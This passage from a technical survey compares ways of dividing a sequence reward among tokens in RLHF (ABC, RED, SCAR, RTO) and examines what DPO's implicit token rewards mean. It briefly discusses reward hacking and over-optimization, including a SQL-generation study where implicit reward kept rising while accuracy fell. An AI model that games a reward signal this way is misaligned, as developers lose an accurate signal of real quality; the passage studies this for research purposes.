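In the preprint's first definition, ABC adds the shares on top of the full score. The shares sum to $R(x,y)$, so the added return is $R(x,y)$ and the total is $2R(x,y)$. With a KL penalty, this has the same effect as halving $\beta$. For the three equally likely responses of the previous section, with $\beta = 1$, this gives:

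| Response | Reward | Optimal probability, score counted once | Optimal probability, score counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The ranking stays the same, but the policy moves further from the reference model. Its average reward rises from 0.66 to 0.79, while its KL divergence rises from 0.08 to 0.27. The original objective, reward minus KL divergence, therefore falls from 0.58 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at average reward would conclude that the double-counted version had learned better.

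Chan and colleagues state their proposition for the reward model's score alone, without the KL penalty. It is true in that form because doubling all rewards doesn't change which responses score highest, but it no longer holds when the objective includes the penalty, as it does in their own training.

In practice they often use a mixture instead. With a mixing weight $b$ between 0 and 1, the reward for token $t$ is

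$$b\, w_t R(x,y) + \begin{cases} (1-b)\,R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

These rewards sum to $R(x,y)$ for every $b$, so the added return is zero and the objective does not change. Chan and colleagues held the total constant across methods, so double counting does not explain their results.

However, they think the guarantee fails at $b = 1$, where only the shares remain. Their argument treats the shares as neutral shaping and the remaining $(1-b)R$ as the real reward, which vanishes at $b = 1$. By the added-return test, $b = 1$ is as safe as any other value, because the shares then add up to the whole score. Their results support this. When they trained a model to write positive film reviews, the average reward rose steadily with $b$ and seemed to peak at $b = 1$. If the shares had been neutral, the model in that run could have learned only to stay near the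 reference model.

The effect of double counting also depends on how developers set $\beta$. Chan and colleagues' training code adjusts $\beta$ to keep the divergence near a target. If the rewards doubled, the code would roughly double $\beta$, which would largely cancel the effect, whereas a fixed $\beta$ would leave it in place.

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) describes a simple way to avoid the problem in multi-turn conversations. Each turn receives the change in a potential that is zero before the first turn and after the last, and the last turn also receives the outcome reward. The last turn therefore gets the outcome reward minus the credit given to earlier turns, so the total is exactly the outcome reward.

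### Rewarding changes in the score

Another way to divide the score is to ask the reward model for its opinion after every token. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, reward each token by how much it changes the score:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

A reward model normally produces its score by applying a small final layer to its representation of the last token. RED applies the same layer at every position, so it needs no further training and little extra computation. Each token's reward is the difference between the scores after and before it is added. Over a finished response, these differences sum to $R(x,y) - R(x,\varnothing)$, where $R(x,\varnothing)$ is the score of the prompt with no response.

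The added return is therefore $-R(x,\varnothing)$, which depends only on the prompt, so RED passes the test. If developers mix RED with the score at the end, the added return is $-b\,R(x,\varnothing)$, which also depends only on the prompt, so the mixture passes too.

Unlike ABC, RED is also potential-based in the strict sense. Its potential is the score of the partial response, set to zero at the end. Li and colleagues make both arguments, but they also describe their rewards as non-Markovian, meaning that the current state and action do not determine them. That description is unnecessary for text, because the current text contains all earlier text and therefore determines both scores, as long as the reward model reads from left to right.

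Reward models learn from finished responses, so their scores for partial responses may be inaccurate. A model may give half a sentence a low score because it is unfinished, then reward the token that completes it. These swings add noise to the token rewards but cancel in their sum.

Li and colleagues also prove that this kind of shaping leaves every token's advantage unchanged. PPO updates the policy using advantages, so with perfect value estimates RED would make no difference. In practice, PPO estimates the advantages with an imperfect value network, and an earlier signal may improve those estimates. Because the objective is the same, any gain must come from better estimates or from the randomness of training.

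### Shapley values

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the reward using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint project. If participants join one at a time, each one's Shapley value is the amount it adds on joining, averaged over all possible orders. In SCAR the participants are pieces of the response, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. The value of a set of pieces is the reward model's score for the response with all the other pieces replaced by blanks. Each piece's Shapley value becomes the reward for its last token.

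Suppose the response is "Yes, until noon", where "Yes" alone scores 1, "until noon" alone scores 0.4 and the whole response scores 2. "Yes" adds 1 if it comes first and 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 if it comes second, for an average of 1.3. The same calculation gives "until noon" 0.7. These averages are Shapley values, which always add up to the total, here 2.

The methods divide the scores of the two "Yes" responses quite differently. The table assumes that ABC gives "Yes" a quarter of the attention in the longer response, and that the bare prompt scores 0.3:

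| Method | Response "Yes": reward for "Yes" | "Yes, until noon": reward for "Yes" | "Yes, until noon": reward for "until noon" | Totals of the two responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the end | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| ABC, shares only | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 and 2 |
| RED | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 and 1.7 |
| SCAR | 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1 and 2 |

In every row, the longer response earns 1 more than the shorter one, so all four lead to the same optimal policy. The score at the end gives "Yes" nothing until the response is over. Of the others, only RED gives "Yes" the same reward in both responses. If a token's share of the reward depends on later text, it can bias PPO's gradients even when the totals are right.

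Cao and colleagues present SCAR as potential-based shaping, but their proof relies on the totals being equal. Equal totals are enough to preserve what is optimized, and this argument avoids the gap in the proof for ABC. SCAR adds zero to the return however it mixes the shares with the score at the end.

The score of a blank response could still break this guarantee. Cao and colleagues define the value of the empty set as zero, but a reward model is unlikely to score a blank response at exactly zero. Software for Shapley values commonly starts from the score of the blank input, so the shares sum to $R(x,y)$ minus that score. Subtracting it does no harm if all blank responses to a prompt score the same, but it favors longer responses if longer blank responses score lower. An implementer can check whether a score is being subtracted by adding up the shares and comparing the total with $R(x,y)$.

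Computing exact Shapley values for $N$ pieces requires scoring all $2^N$ possible sets of them. Cao and colleagues reduce this to roughly $N^2$ scores by grouping the pieces and treating other groups as blocks. Using larger pieces also reduces computation. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with single tokens and 7 with phrases, for similar rewards. The method also requires a reward model that can judge text with pieces missing, so it can't use a program that only checks the final answer to a math problem.

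### Do the shares help?

The experiments of 2024 and 2025 used models small by today's standards. Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both used PPO throughout, training models to write positive film reviews, summarize Reddit posts and hold helpful dialogues. The scores below are comparable only within a row, since the reward models differ. Chan and colleagues report averages over training, while Cao and colleagues report scores on test prompts after training.

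| Study and task | Model | Score at the end | Equal shares | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | ABC: 8.32 |
| Chan and colleagues, summaries | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 | 9.03 | ABC: 9.18 |
| Chan and colleagues, dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion | 5.78 | 6.44 | ABC: 6.55 |
| Cao and colleagues, reviews | GPT-2 | 6.86 | 7.73 | SCAR: 9.27 |
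| Cao and colleagues, summaries | Pythia, 1 billion | 1.60 | 1.68 | SCAR: 4.35 |
| Cao and colleagues, dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion | 6.93 | 6.17 | SCAR: 7.31 |

The proposed method performs best in every row, but the results for equal shares are inconsistent between the two studies. Equal shares hurt on reviews and helped on dialogue in the first study, and did the reverse in the second, even though Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' code for both tasks. Measuring at different times may explain part of this. For summaries, Cao and colleagues switched to other code because they had trouble reproducing the results.

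In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, equal shares achieved most of ABC's gain without any information about which tokens mattered. In their test of response length, which forced reviews to be 140 to 160 tokens long, training often collapsed when the score came at the end but stayed stable with every method that used token rewards. So at least some of the benefit seems to come from receiving rewards earlier, however they are divided. Better training settings might have rescued some of the failed runs, but Chan and colleagues did not search for them extensively.

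AI judges also preferred responses from models trained with ABC or SCAR to those from ordinary training. ABC won 69% of dialogue comparisons. SCAR won 61% of summary comparisons and 56% of dialogue comparisons, and it beat ABC in 60% and 55%, respectively.

Li and colleagues found much less support for ABC. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested ABC on two of them. On general questions, the LLaMA model scored 1.46 after ordinary PPO, −0.43 with ABC and 3.48 with RED. For LLaMA 3, the scores were 3.97, 2.48 and 5.63. ABC also scored below PPO on summaries. Li and colleagues suspect that attention does not capture what determines the reward model's score. Cao and colleagues show an example in which ABC gives much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the important words before it, which is hardly different from giving the whole score at the end.

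RED's gains vary widely. On summaries, LLaMA's score rose from 0.218 to 0.222, while Qwen2.5's rose from 0.62 to 1.67. When GPT-4 compared answers to general questions from LLaMA trained with RED and with PPO, it judged RED's better in 33% of cases and PPO's better in 19.5%, with ties in the rest.

Two of Li and colleagues' additional experiments are directly relevant to the guarantee. In one, they added random noise to the token rewards and corrected the last token so that the total stayed the same. Training with these rewards still did better than training with the whole score given at the end, even when the noise was about as large as the variation in the rewards themselves. In the other, they removed the prompt-only constant in equal shares across the tokens. The test score dropped from 3.48 to 2.77, although the constant cannot affect the optimal policy. The score on the training prompts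 barely changed (3.35 against 3.34), so the drop may be due to differences in generalization or to chance.

A higher reward also doesn't show that a method optimized the objective better, as the double-counting example illustrates. Li and colleagues report that RED moved the policy further from the reference model than PPO did with the same penalty weight. Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues plot reward against divergence, which is a fairer comparison. Each group found that its method generally earned more reward than ordinary training at the same divergence.

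RED does not change the objective, but in one of Li and colleagues' experiments, training with it ended at a policy that scored lower on that objective. The task combined helpfulness with harmlessness, and the reward was a helpfulness score minus a harm score, divided by two. With RLOO, a simpler algorithm than PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt, RED raised LLaMA's helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27. But the harm score rose from 0.85 to 2.05, so the combined reward fell from 0.24 to 0.11. The share of safe responses dropped from 44% to 37%.

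### Newer ways of dividing credit

Later methods mostly aim to improve the weights. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) learns them with a network and divides each by their sum, so they always add up to one. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training Free Reward Attribution* (2026) derives them from the gradient of the reward with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. It reports gains of 4.9% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, and 11.5% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, both relative to a plain outcome reward. Gradient-based shares do not in general add up to the score, so the guarantee depends on rescaling them.

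Other recent methods divide the advantage instead of the reward. *ARCA* (2026) multiplies the response's advantage by a nonnegative weight for each token, with the weights summing to one. *ProbePO* (2026) shifts credit between parts of a response while keeping the average token advantage at its GRPO value. These conditions resemble the one for rewards but do not provide the same guarantee. The total is what matters for rewards because a token's reward counts towards the return of every token before it, whereas a token's advantage scales only the update for that token. Moving advantage from one token to another therefore changes which choices the update strengthens, even if the sum stays the same.

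## What do the token rewards inside a DPO-trained model mean?

Every DPO-trained model gives each token an implicit token reward, $\beta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$, where $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far and $a$ is the next token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues work out what this reward would mean in a perfectly trained model. The evidence is mixed on how much of that meaning carries over to real models.

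### An advantage, if training is perfect

Suppose that the raters' preferences come from some token reward $r(s,a)$, which may be zero until the last token. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that any policy can expect to earn from the partial response $s$ onwards, after paying the KL penalty on the tokens still to come. A finished response has nothing left to earn, so its value is zero. Writing the token $a$ earns $r(s,a)$ and leads to the longer text $s'$, so the Q-value of that token is

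$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s')$$

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses what a choice is worth now through the value one step later. Choosing the next token under a KL penalty is a small version of choosing a whole response, so the solution has the same form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

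This policy is "soft-optimal": better tokens become more likely, but the best token does not take all the probability. Taking logarithms and substituting the Bellman equation gives the central identity:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The implicit token reward equals the true token reward plus the change in value that the token brings about. That is an advantage, so a token gets credit for the future it opens up as well as for what it earns at once. (Rafailov and colleagues fold the reference model's log-probability into the Q-value. In that form the Q-values correspond to the network's logits, the raw scores it turns into next-token probabilities, hence their subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function*.)

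In the shop example, with $\beta = 1$ and each response's reward arriving at its end, the numbers are:

| Token | Reward | Value before | Value after | Implicit token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0 | 1.027 | 0 | −1.027 |
| "Yes" | 0 | 1.027 | 1.523 | 0.496 |
| Stopping after "Yes" | 1 | 1.523 | 0 | −0.523 |
| "until noon" | 2 | 1.523 | 0 | 0.477 |

"Yes" has a reward of 0 but gets a positive implicit reward because it leads towards the best response. Stopping after "Yes" gets a negative implicit reward even though it has a reward of 1, because the value before stopping was 1.523. A negative implicit reward therefore means that the value before the token was higher than the token's reward plus the value after it, not that raters dislike the token.

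The implicit rewards over a finished response add up to $R(x,y) - V^*(x)$ because the intermediate values cancel. Here $V^*(x)$ is the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the DPO derivation.

### What Theorem 1 leaves open

Rafailov and colleagues state the general result as their Theorem 1. For any reference model and any $\beta > 0$, every class of token rewards that fits the Bradley-Terry model of whole responses has a member of the form $\beta \log \pi - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO can therefore represent any such preferences, even though it can only learn token rewards of this form. The theorem requires both responses in a comparison to start from the same prompt and to be finished.

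Two token rewards belong to the same class if they differ by potential-based shaping. The paper's definition puts no condition on the potential at the end of a response, and without one, any two token rewards on a tree would count as equivalent. The theorem supplies this condition by setting the value of every finished response to zero.

Comparisons of finished responses depend only on total reward, so DPO cannot distinguish between reward functions in the same class. Suppose that in the shop example "Yes" earns 1 as soon as it appears, "until noon" earns another 1, and stopping earns nothing. The totals are still 0, 1 and 2. The value after "Yes" drops from 1.523 to 0.523, because 1 point has already been given, and all four implicit rewards are the same as in the table. The DPO model therefore can't be used to determine whether raters valued the word "Yes" or only the complete answer.

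DPO picks out one member of the class because the model's next-token probabilities add up to one. As a result, if we treat the implicit token rewards as the true rewards, the formula for $V^*$ gives a value of zero at every partial response. Ng and colleagues recommended this shaping for fast learning. It's a sensible convention, but it doesn't come from the raters' judgments.

The paper also proves (Lemma 1) that token rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. The proof works backwards from the ends of the tree. At the last token where two rewards differ, all later rewards are equal, so the Q-values must differ there. The true reward still can't be recovered from the model's policy, because the policy determines Q-values only up to a constant at each partial response. Raising all logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. As Rafailov and colleagues point out,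 each choice of constants corresponds to a different token reward in the same class.

The identity also is not evidence of learning, because any language model is the optimal policy for some token reward, namely its own log-ratio against the reference. Even a badly trained model's implicit token rewards are valid advantages, but for a reward other than the intended one.

### Finite data constrain only sums

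Unlimited comparisons among all possible responses to a prompt would determine the probability of every token, and therefore every implicit token reward. But real datasets often contain only one pair of responses per prompt.

Suppose that the shop data compare only "Yes, until noon" with "No", and that raters choose the longer answer 88% of the time. The DPO loss is then lowest when the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 2. Many policies achieve this, including these three:

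| Fitted policy | Implicit reward of "Yes" | Of "until noon" | Of "No" | Difference between totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The optimal policy from before | 0.496 | 0.477 | −1.027 | 2.000 |
| Changes only the first token | 0.566 | 0 | −1.434 | 2.000 |
| Makes "until noon" twice as likely after "Yes" | 0.454 | 0.693 | −0.853 | 2.000 |

All three have the same loss. They differ in whether they give any credit for mentioning the closing time, and the data can't show which is right. A comparison that includes the plain answer "Yes" would separate the contributions of the two tokens.

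So if a real DPO model assigns credit sensibly, it must be because of how the network generalizes. Thousands of other pairs may have penalized invented facts in different contexts, and a network that learns to make invented facts less likely in general will lower the right token's probability here. But it could just as well learn a cue that tends to accompany good responses instead. Rafailov and colleagues say that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

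### Evidence that the credit lands in sensible places

Their own demonstration uses Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, after DPO training on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 in an interview, received an offer at the bottom of it, and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the altered tokens and little elsewhere. The second error stood out even though it followed the first, so the model had not simply lowered the reward for every token after "250k". Two other examples, with an invented "busted knee" and a misplaced "iPhone", look similar.

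These hand-picked cases contain planted factual errors, which are probably the easiest kind to localize. Rafailov and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative and call for a larger study.

Their second test is quantitative but less direct. Beam search writes several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Summing the identity over the first tokens of a response, from $s_0 = x$ to $s_K$, gives

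$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\big(r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big) + V^*(s_K) = V^*(x) + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A reward-guided search would maximize the left side, which adds the reward so far, a term for staying close to the reference model, and the value of what can still follow. The right side is $\beta$ times the log-probability under the optimal policy, plus a constant. If the DPO model is close to optimal, searching for text it considers likely is therefore the same as searching for reward, and requires no separate value network.

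Searching with five beams instead of one raised win rates by 10 to 15 points on 256 held-out prompts, with GPT-4 comparing each summary to the one human raters had preferred. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long text. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimization, in which a stronger search finds responses that the implicit reward overrates. A PPO-trained model behaved similarly, improving with two beams and declining with more.

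The gain at five beams suggests that token rewards summed over a partial response carry useful information. It is weak evidence about the rewards of single tokens, because many ways of dividing credit among them would rank the candidates similarly. Beam search has also long improved text from models without preference training, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the rewards.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, used token scores to choose which tokens to train on. They trained a small model of about one billion parameters with DPO and used its log-ratios to score every token in a dataset of some 61,000 pairs. They then trained five other models, most of them larger, on only the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in preferred responses and the lowest-scoring 30% in rejected ones. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult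 prompts with an AI judge, all five did better than they did with ordinary DPO. LLaMA2-Chat-7B, for example, won 10.3% of comparisons, compared with 8.5% after ordinary DPO.

The methods in that comparison also differ in their loss functions. SimPO, whose loss is closer to Yang and colleagues' but which uses all tokens, reached 9.6%, so token selection probably accounts for less than the full gain. Better evidence comes from varying the small model that scores the tokens. When they trained it on less than 40% of the data, training their smallest target model on the tokens it picked made that model worse. For the 13-billion-parameter target model, the threshold was 70%. With the whole dataset, a scoring model of 1.4 billion parameters led to a win rate 9 points higher than one of 70 million on AlpacaEval 2, another test with an AI judge. The choice of tokens evidently matters, and choosing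 them well takes a good deal of data.

### Evidence that the token values are unreliable

A later example contradicts the job-offer example. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows nearly uniform token rewards for a preferred and a rejected response after DPO training. Several wrong tokens in the rejected response, including a mistaken "13", get lower rewards, but the rewards don't reflect subtler differences between the two responses. This is again a single pair, and it comes from a paper that proposes a competing method.

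Highlighted tokens may not reflect preference learning. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B under two prompts, one that describes a user, for example as preferring mornings, and one that leaves the profile empty. The differences in log-probability concentrate on the tokens related to the profile, even though the model was not trained on the user's preferences. The paper treats this as support for using prompted models as token-level guides. But it also means that a log-ratio can be large on the relevant words without any preference training, so highlights on plausible tokens are weak evidence that DPO identified which tokens led raters to prefer a response.

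*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) measured how stable the token rewards are. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 preference pairs and followed 200 test samples through 15 checkpoints. At each checkpoint they ranked tokens by the size of their implicit reward, ignoring the sign. The top fifth of tokens early in training overlapped with the top fifth late in training by only 56%. Chance would give 20%, so the early rankings contain some lasting information, but a large part of the list changes.

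The rankings also move closer to the final checkpoint's ranking as training proceeds. Zhao and colleagues infer that DPO token rewards overrate punctuation and line breaks, an earlier complaint about them, only early in training. This seems too optimistic. Late checkpoints will resemble the last one whether or not its ranking is right, and we cannot learn which tokens deserved the credit by comparing checkpoints.

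Their data on noise are more useful. The variance of each token's implicit reward over the second half of training had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Where many continuations are plausible, a small change in the policy can shift the log-ratio considerably. The correlation was strongest for tokens with small rewards and weakened for those with large ones. The token rewards are therefore least reliable where the reference model was unsure and the reward is small.

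The method weights each token's part in the DPO loss using its current implicit reward and this entropy. Freezing these token weights after a warm-up raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 only from 41.7% to 42.3%, while updating them continuously raised it to 47.2%. The warm-up covers about 4% of training, so the frozen version tests very early token rewards.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that shaping makes the implicit token reward non-unique, and say they simply adopt the version DPO produces. The choice affects any method that ranks tokens by these rewards. In the shop example, "Yes" has a reward of 0, 1 or 0.496 depending on which member of the class we choose, so its rank changes even though the optimal policy stays the same.

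The most serious doubts are about the sums of the token rewards. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of scoring a response with the same underlying model and preference data. The implicit reward model uses the DPO log-ratio, while the explicit one adds a small output layer that computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response.

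In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four hand-written responses expressing agreement counted as preferred and four expressing disagreement as rejected. Both types of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the wrong paraphrase.

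This happens because raising the probability of one word takes probability away from the words that could have replaced it, including synonyms. Razin and colleagues derive this for a simplified case in which training changes only the network's last layer. In that case, an update on a preferred response affects another response through every pair of tokens, one from each response. The effect is positive when the tokens match and their contexts are similar. It is likely to be negative when the tokens differ but each would have been plausible in the other's place. Razin and colleagues also prove that when responses are a single token, an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens it never saw in training.

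The paraphrase test is extreme because it has only eight training responses. With a standard preference dataset and six models of one to eight billion parameters, explicit models still did better more often than implicit ones when the researchers paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. They also did better on ordinary test data. The implicit models depend more on exact wording, but they did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for models trained on general chat.

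Razin and colleagues found evidence against the idea that implicit reward models struggle because they must also learn to write good responses. They tested implicit and explicit models on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though it could not produce a single valid route.

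These experiments score whole responses, but under perfect training, a response's implicit token rewards add up to its sequence reward minus a constant. So if the sums put two paraphrases in the wrong order, at least some of their token rewards cannot be the advantages that the raters' preferences imply.

### A rising implicit reward can mean drift

In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that implicit reward can rise during training while the quality of responses falls. Their models translated questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. When the training responses contained only the finished query, DPO lowered accuracy for six of ten models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose and then fell, while the average implicit reward of the model's own responses kept rising. The share of queries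 that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. In one of these queries, a wrong token that never occurred in the training data had an exceptionally high implicit reward.

Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking and say the model wrongly believes its outputs are improving. A simpler explanation is that the average implicit reward of a model's own responses is, by definition, $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model, so it grows whenever the model drifts, whether its outputs get better or worse. When Liu and colleagues added written reasoning steps to the training responses, DPO improved all ten models. For Qwen, the implicit reward then levelled off together with accuracy, and the share of queries that failed to run fell from 7.6% to 5.1%.

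The average implicit reward is negative on text from the reference model, where it equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often makes preferred responses less likely. Developers usually first train the reference model on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble its own output, and their average implicit reward has to fall below zero as the policy moves away from the reference model. In their experiment, the rewards of preferred and rejected responses both declined while the gap between them grew. Without that first stage, the rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero. The sign of a token's implicit reward thus depends partly on how developers prepared the reference model, so it is safer to compare rewards between responses to the same prompt than to interpret them on their own.

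### When raters compare unfinished text

Everything so far assumes that raters compare finished responses. If they instead compare fragments, such as two possible next steps in a proof, the values at the ends no longer cancel, and the result depends on how raters judge the fragments.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two models of how raters choose between fragments of behaviour. Under partial return, a rater adds up the rewards inside each fragment. Under regret, the rater judges how far each fragment fell short of the best possible behaviour, taking into account where it starts and ends. In one of the paper's examples, every move costs 1 and both fragments have two moves, so both have a partial return of −2. One fragment follows the best route, and the other ends up 4 points worse off. Partial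 return predicts an even split between the two, while regret predicts that 98% of raters prefer the better route.

The sum of the advantages in a fragment equals its negative regret. When two responses to the same prompt are both finished, their starting values are equal and their final values are zero, so the two models make identical predictions and shaping can't be detected in ordinary DPO data.

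Partial return and regret make different predictions when raters compare fragments. Suppose that raters compare "Yes", with the rest still to come, with "No". If the reward arrives only at the end, neither fragment has earned anything, so partial return predicts that raters will prefer "Yes" 50% of the time. If "Yes" earns 1 immediately, it predicts 73%. If raters judge by partial return, their preferences between fragments would therefore show which token reward they hold, even though both token rewards gave the same preferences between finished responses. Raters who judge by regret would have the same preferences under both token rewards. Knox and colleagues define regret without a KL penalty, but with the values from the shop table, the difference in advantage is 1.523 for both token rewards, which gives a prediction of 82%.

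*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) introduced the regret model and found that it described people's choices better than partial return did. The paper also proved that unlimited preferences based on regret identify the optimal policies, which preferences based on partial return do not always do. However, the study used small grid tasks, and people may judge half-finished text differently.

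If raters judge by regret, a developer who assumes they judge by partial return will learn advantages and mistake them for rewards. In the setting that Knox and colleagues study, which has no KL penalty, this mistake doesn't change the optimal policies if the advantages are exact. The highest advantage in every state is zero, so no policy can gain by accepting a loss now for a benefit later.

Learned advantages are less safe to use as rewards. The fragments in these comparisons have equal lengths, so adding the same constant to every step changes no prediction, and the data can't determine that constant. The constant matters a great deal once the developer treats the advantages as rewards. In the grid tasks, a positive total around some loop rewards the agent for never finishing, and a negative total around every loop pushes it to finish even when it should carry on. Over 1,080 runs, Knox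 and colleagues compared using the learned advantages as rewards with choosing the action that has the highest advantage, which the constant doesn't affect. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the bias toward or against finishing correctly predicted which approach did better.

Text has no loops, but the constant still adds a bonus or penalty for length that no rater asked for. Knox and colleagues reduce the problem by including fragments that run past the end of an episode, where every further step earns zero. This moves the best advantage in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. DPO's log-ratios have no free constant because next-token probabilities must sum to one. But applying the DPO loss to fragments compares sums of advantages, which assumes that raters judge by regret.

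Chat training may already involve comparisons of this kind, because a rater who chooses between two replies mid-conversation sees each reply in full but not the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues suggest that the reward models behind ChatGPT and similar systems may therefore have learned advantages. The usual practice of optimizing each reply separately would then be justified, since an advantage already includes the reply's effect on later turns. Adding these scores up over a whole conversation would bring back the arbitrary constant as a reward or penalty for each extra turn.

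## What happens when DPO token rewards are used to train another model?

A DPO model's log-ratios give a score for every token without extra labelling, so developers have used them to train a second model. Over a finished response, these scores add up to the DPO model's estimate of the sequence reward, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This total differs between responses, so by the added-return test, adding the scores to the second model's reward generally changes the optimal policy.

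### A second estimate of the same reward

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, introduce Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). They train a DPO model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$, freeze it, and then use PPO to train a new policy $\pi$ with the reward

$$r_t = \beta_1\, \rho^{\text{dpo}}_t - \beta_2\, \rho_t + \begin{cases} \beta_3 R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

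Here $\rho^{\text{dpo}}_t$ and $\rho_t$ are the log-ratios of token $t$ against the reference model, the first for the DPO model and the second for the new policy. The second term is the usual KL penalty, and $R$ comes from an ordinary reward model. Over a finished response, the first term adds up to $\beta_1 \log(\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, so the optimal policy is

$$\pi_{\text{RTO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2} e^{\beta_3 R(x,y)/\beta_2}$$

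Zhong and colleagues trained the DPO model with $\beta = 0.1$ and set $\beta_1 = 0.05$, $\beta_2 = 0.01$ and $\beta_3 = 1$. RTO therefore adds half of the DPO estimate to the full score. If both estimates are right, the combined reward is one and a half times the true reward, which keeps the ranking of responses but weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

Any errors in the DPO estimate become part of the training objective. Suppose an error makes the DPO model give a response 2.7 times its proper probability, a log-ratio error of 1. Since $\beta_1/\beta_2 = 5$, this error multiplies the response's odds in the RTO optimum by $e^5$, or about 150. The training code normalizes rewards, which may change the exact factor, and PPO is unlikely to reach this optimum in a single pass over the data.

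Take again the three equally likely responses A, B and C, with rewards 1, 0 and 0.5, and let C be the long one. Set $\beta_2 = 1$ and add the DPO estimate at full weight. In the last two columns, the DPO model overrates C by 1.5:

| Response | Score only | With an accurate DPO estimate | With C overrated | With C overrated, total subtracted on the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
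| B | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

The error makes C the most likely response, although the ordinary reward model still scores A higher. Response length is a realistic concern. Zhong and colleagues say they include $R$ partly because it helps prevent extremely long or short responses, which suggests that the DPO rewards alone do not reliably prevent them.

### Earlier rewards or a different goal?

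The last column of the table corresponds to a version Zhong and colleagues call RS-PPO. It gives the DPO token rewards as RTO does, but subtracts their total on the last token, so the added return is zero. This is potential-based shaping, with the running total of these rewards as the potential. If the DPO model were perfect, this potential would be proportional to the value of each partial response, apart from a constant for each prompt, which is close to what Ng and colleagues recommend.

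Zhong and colleagues also tested the reverse change, keeping RTO's total but paying all of it on the last token (DDPO) or at the end of each sentence (Semi-RTO). Together with ordinary PPO, these versions separate the timing of the rewards from their total. All started from the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The scores are win rates with an AI judge, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard:

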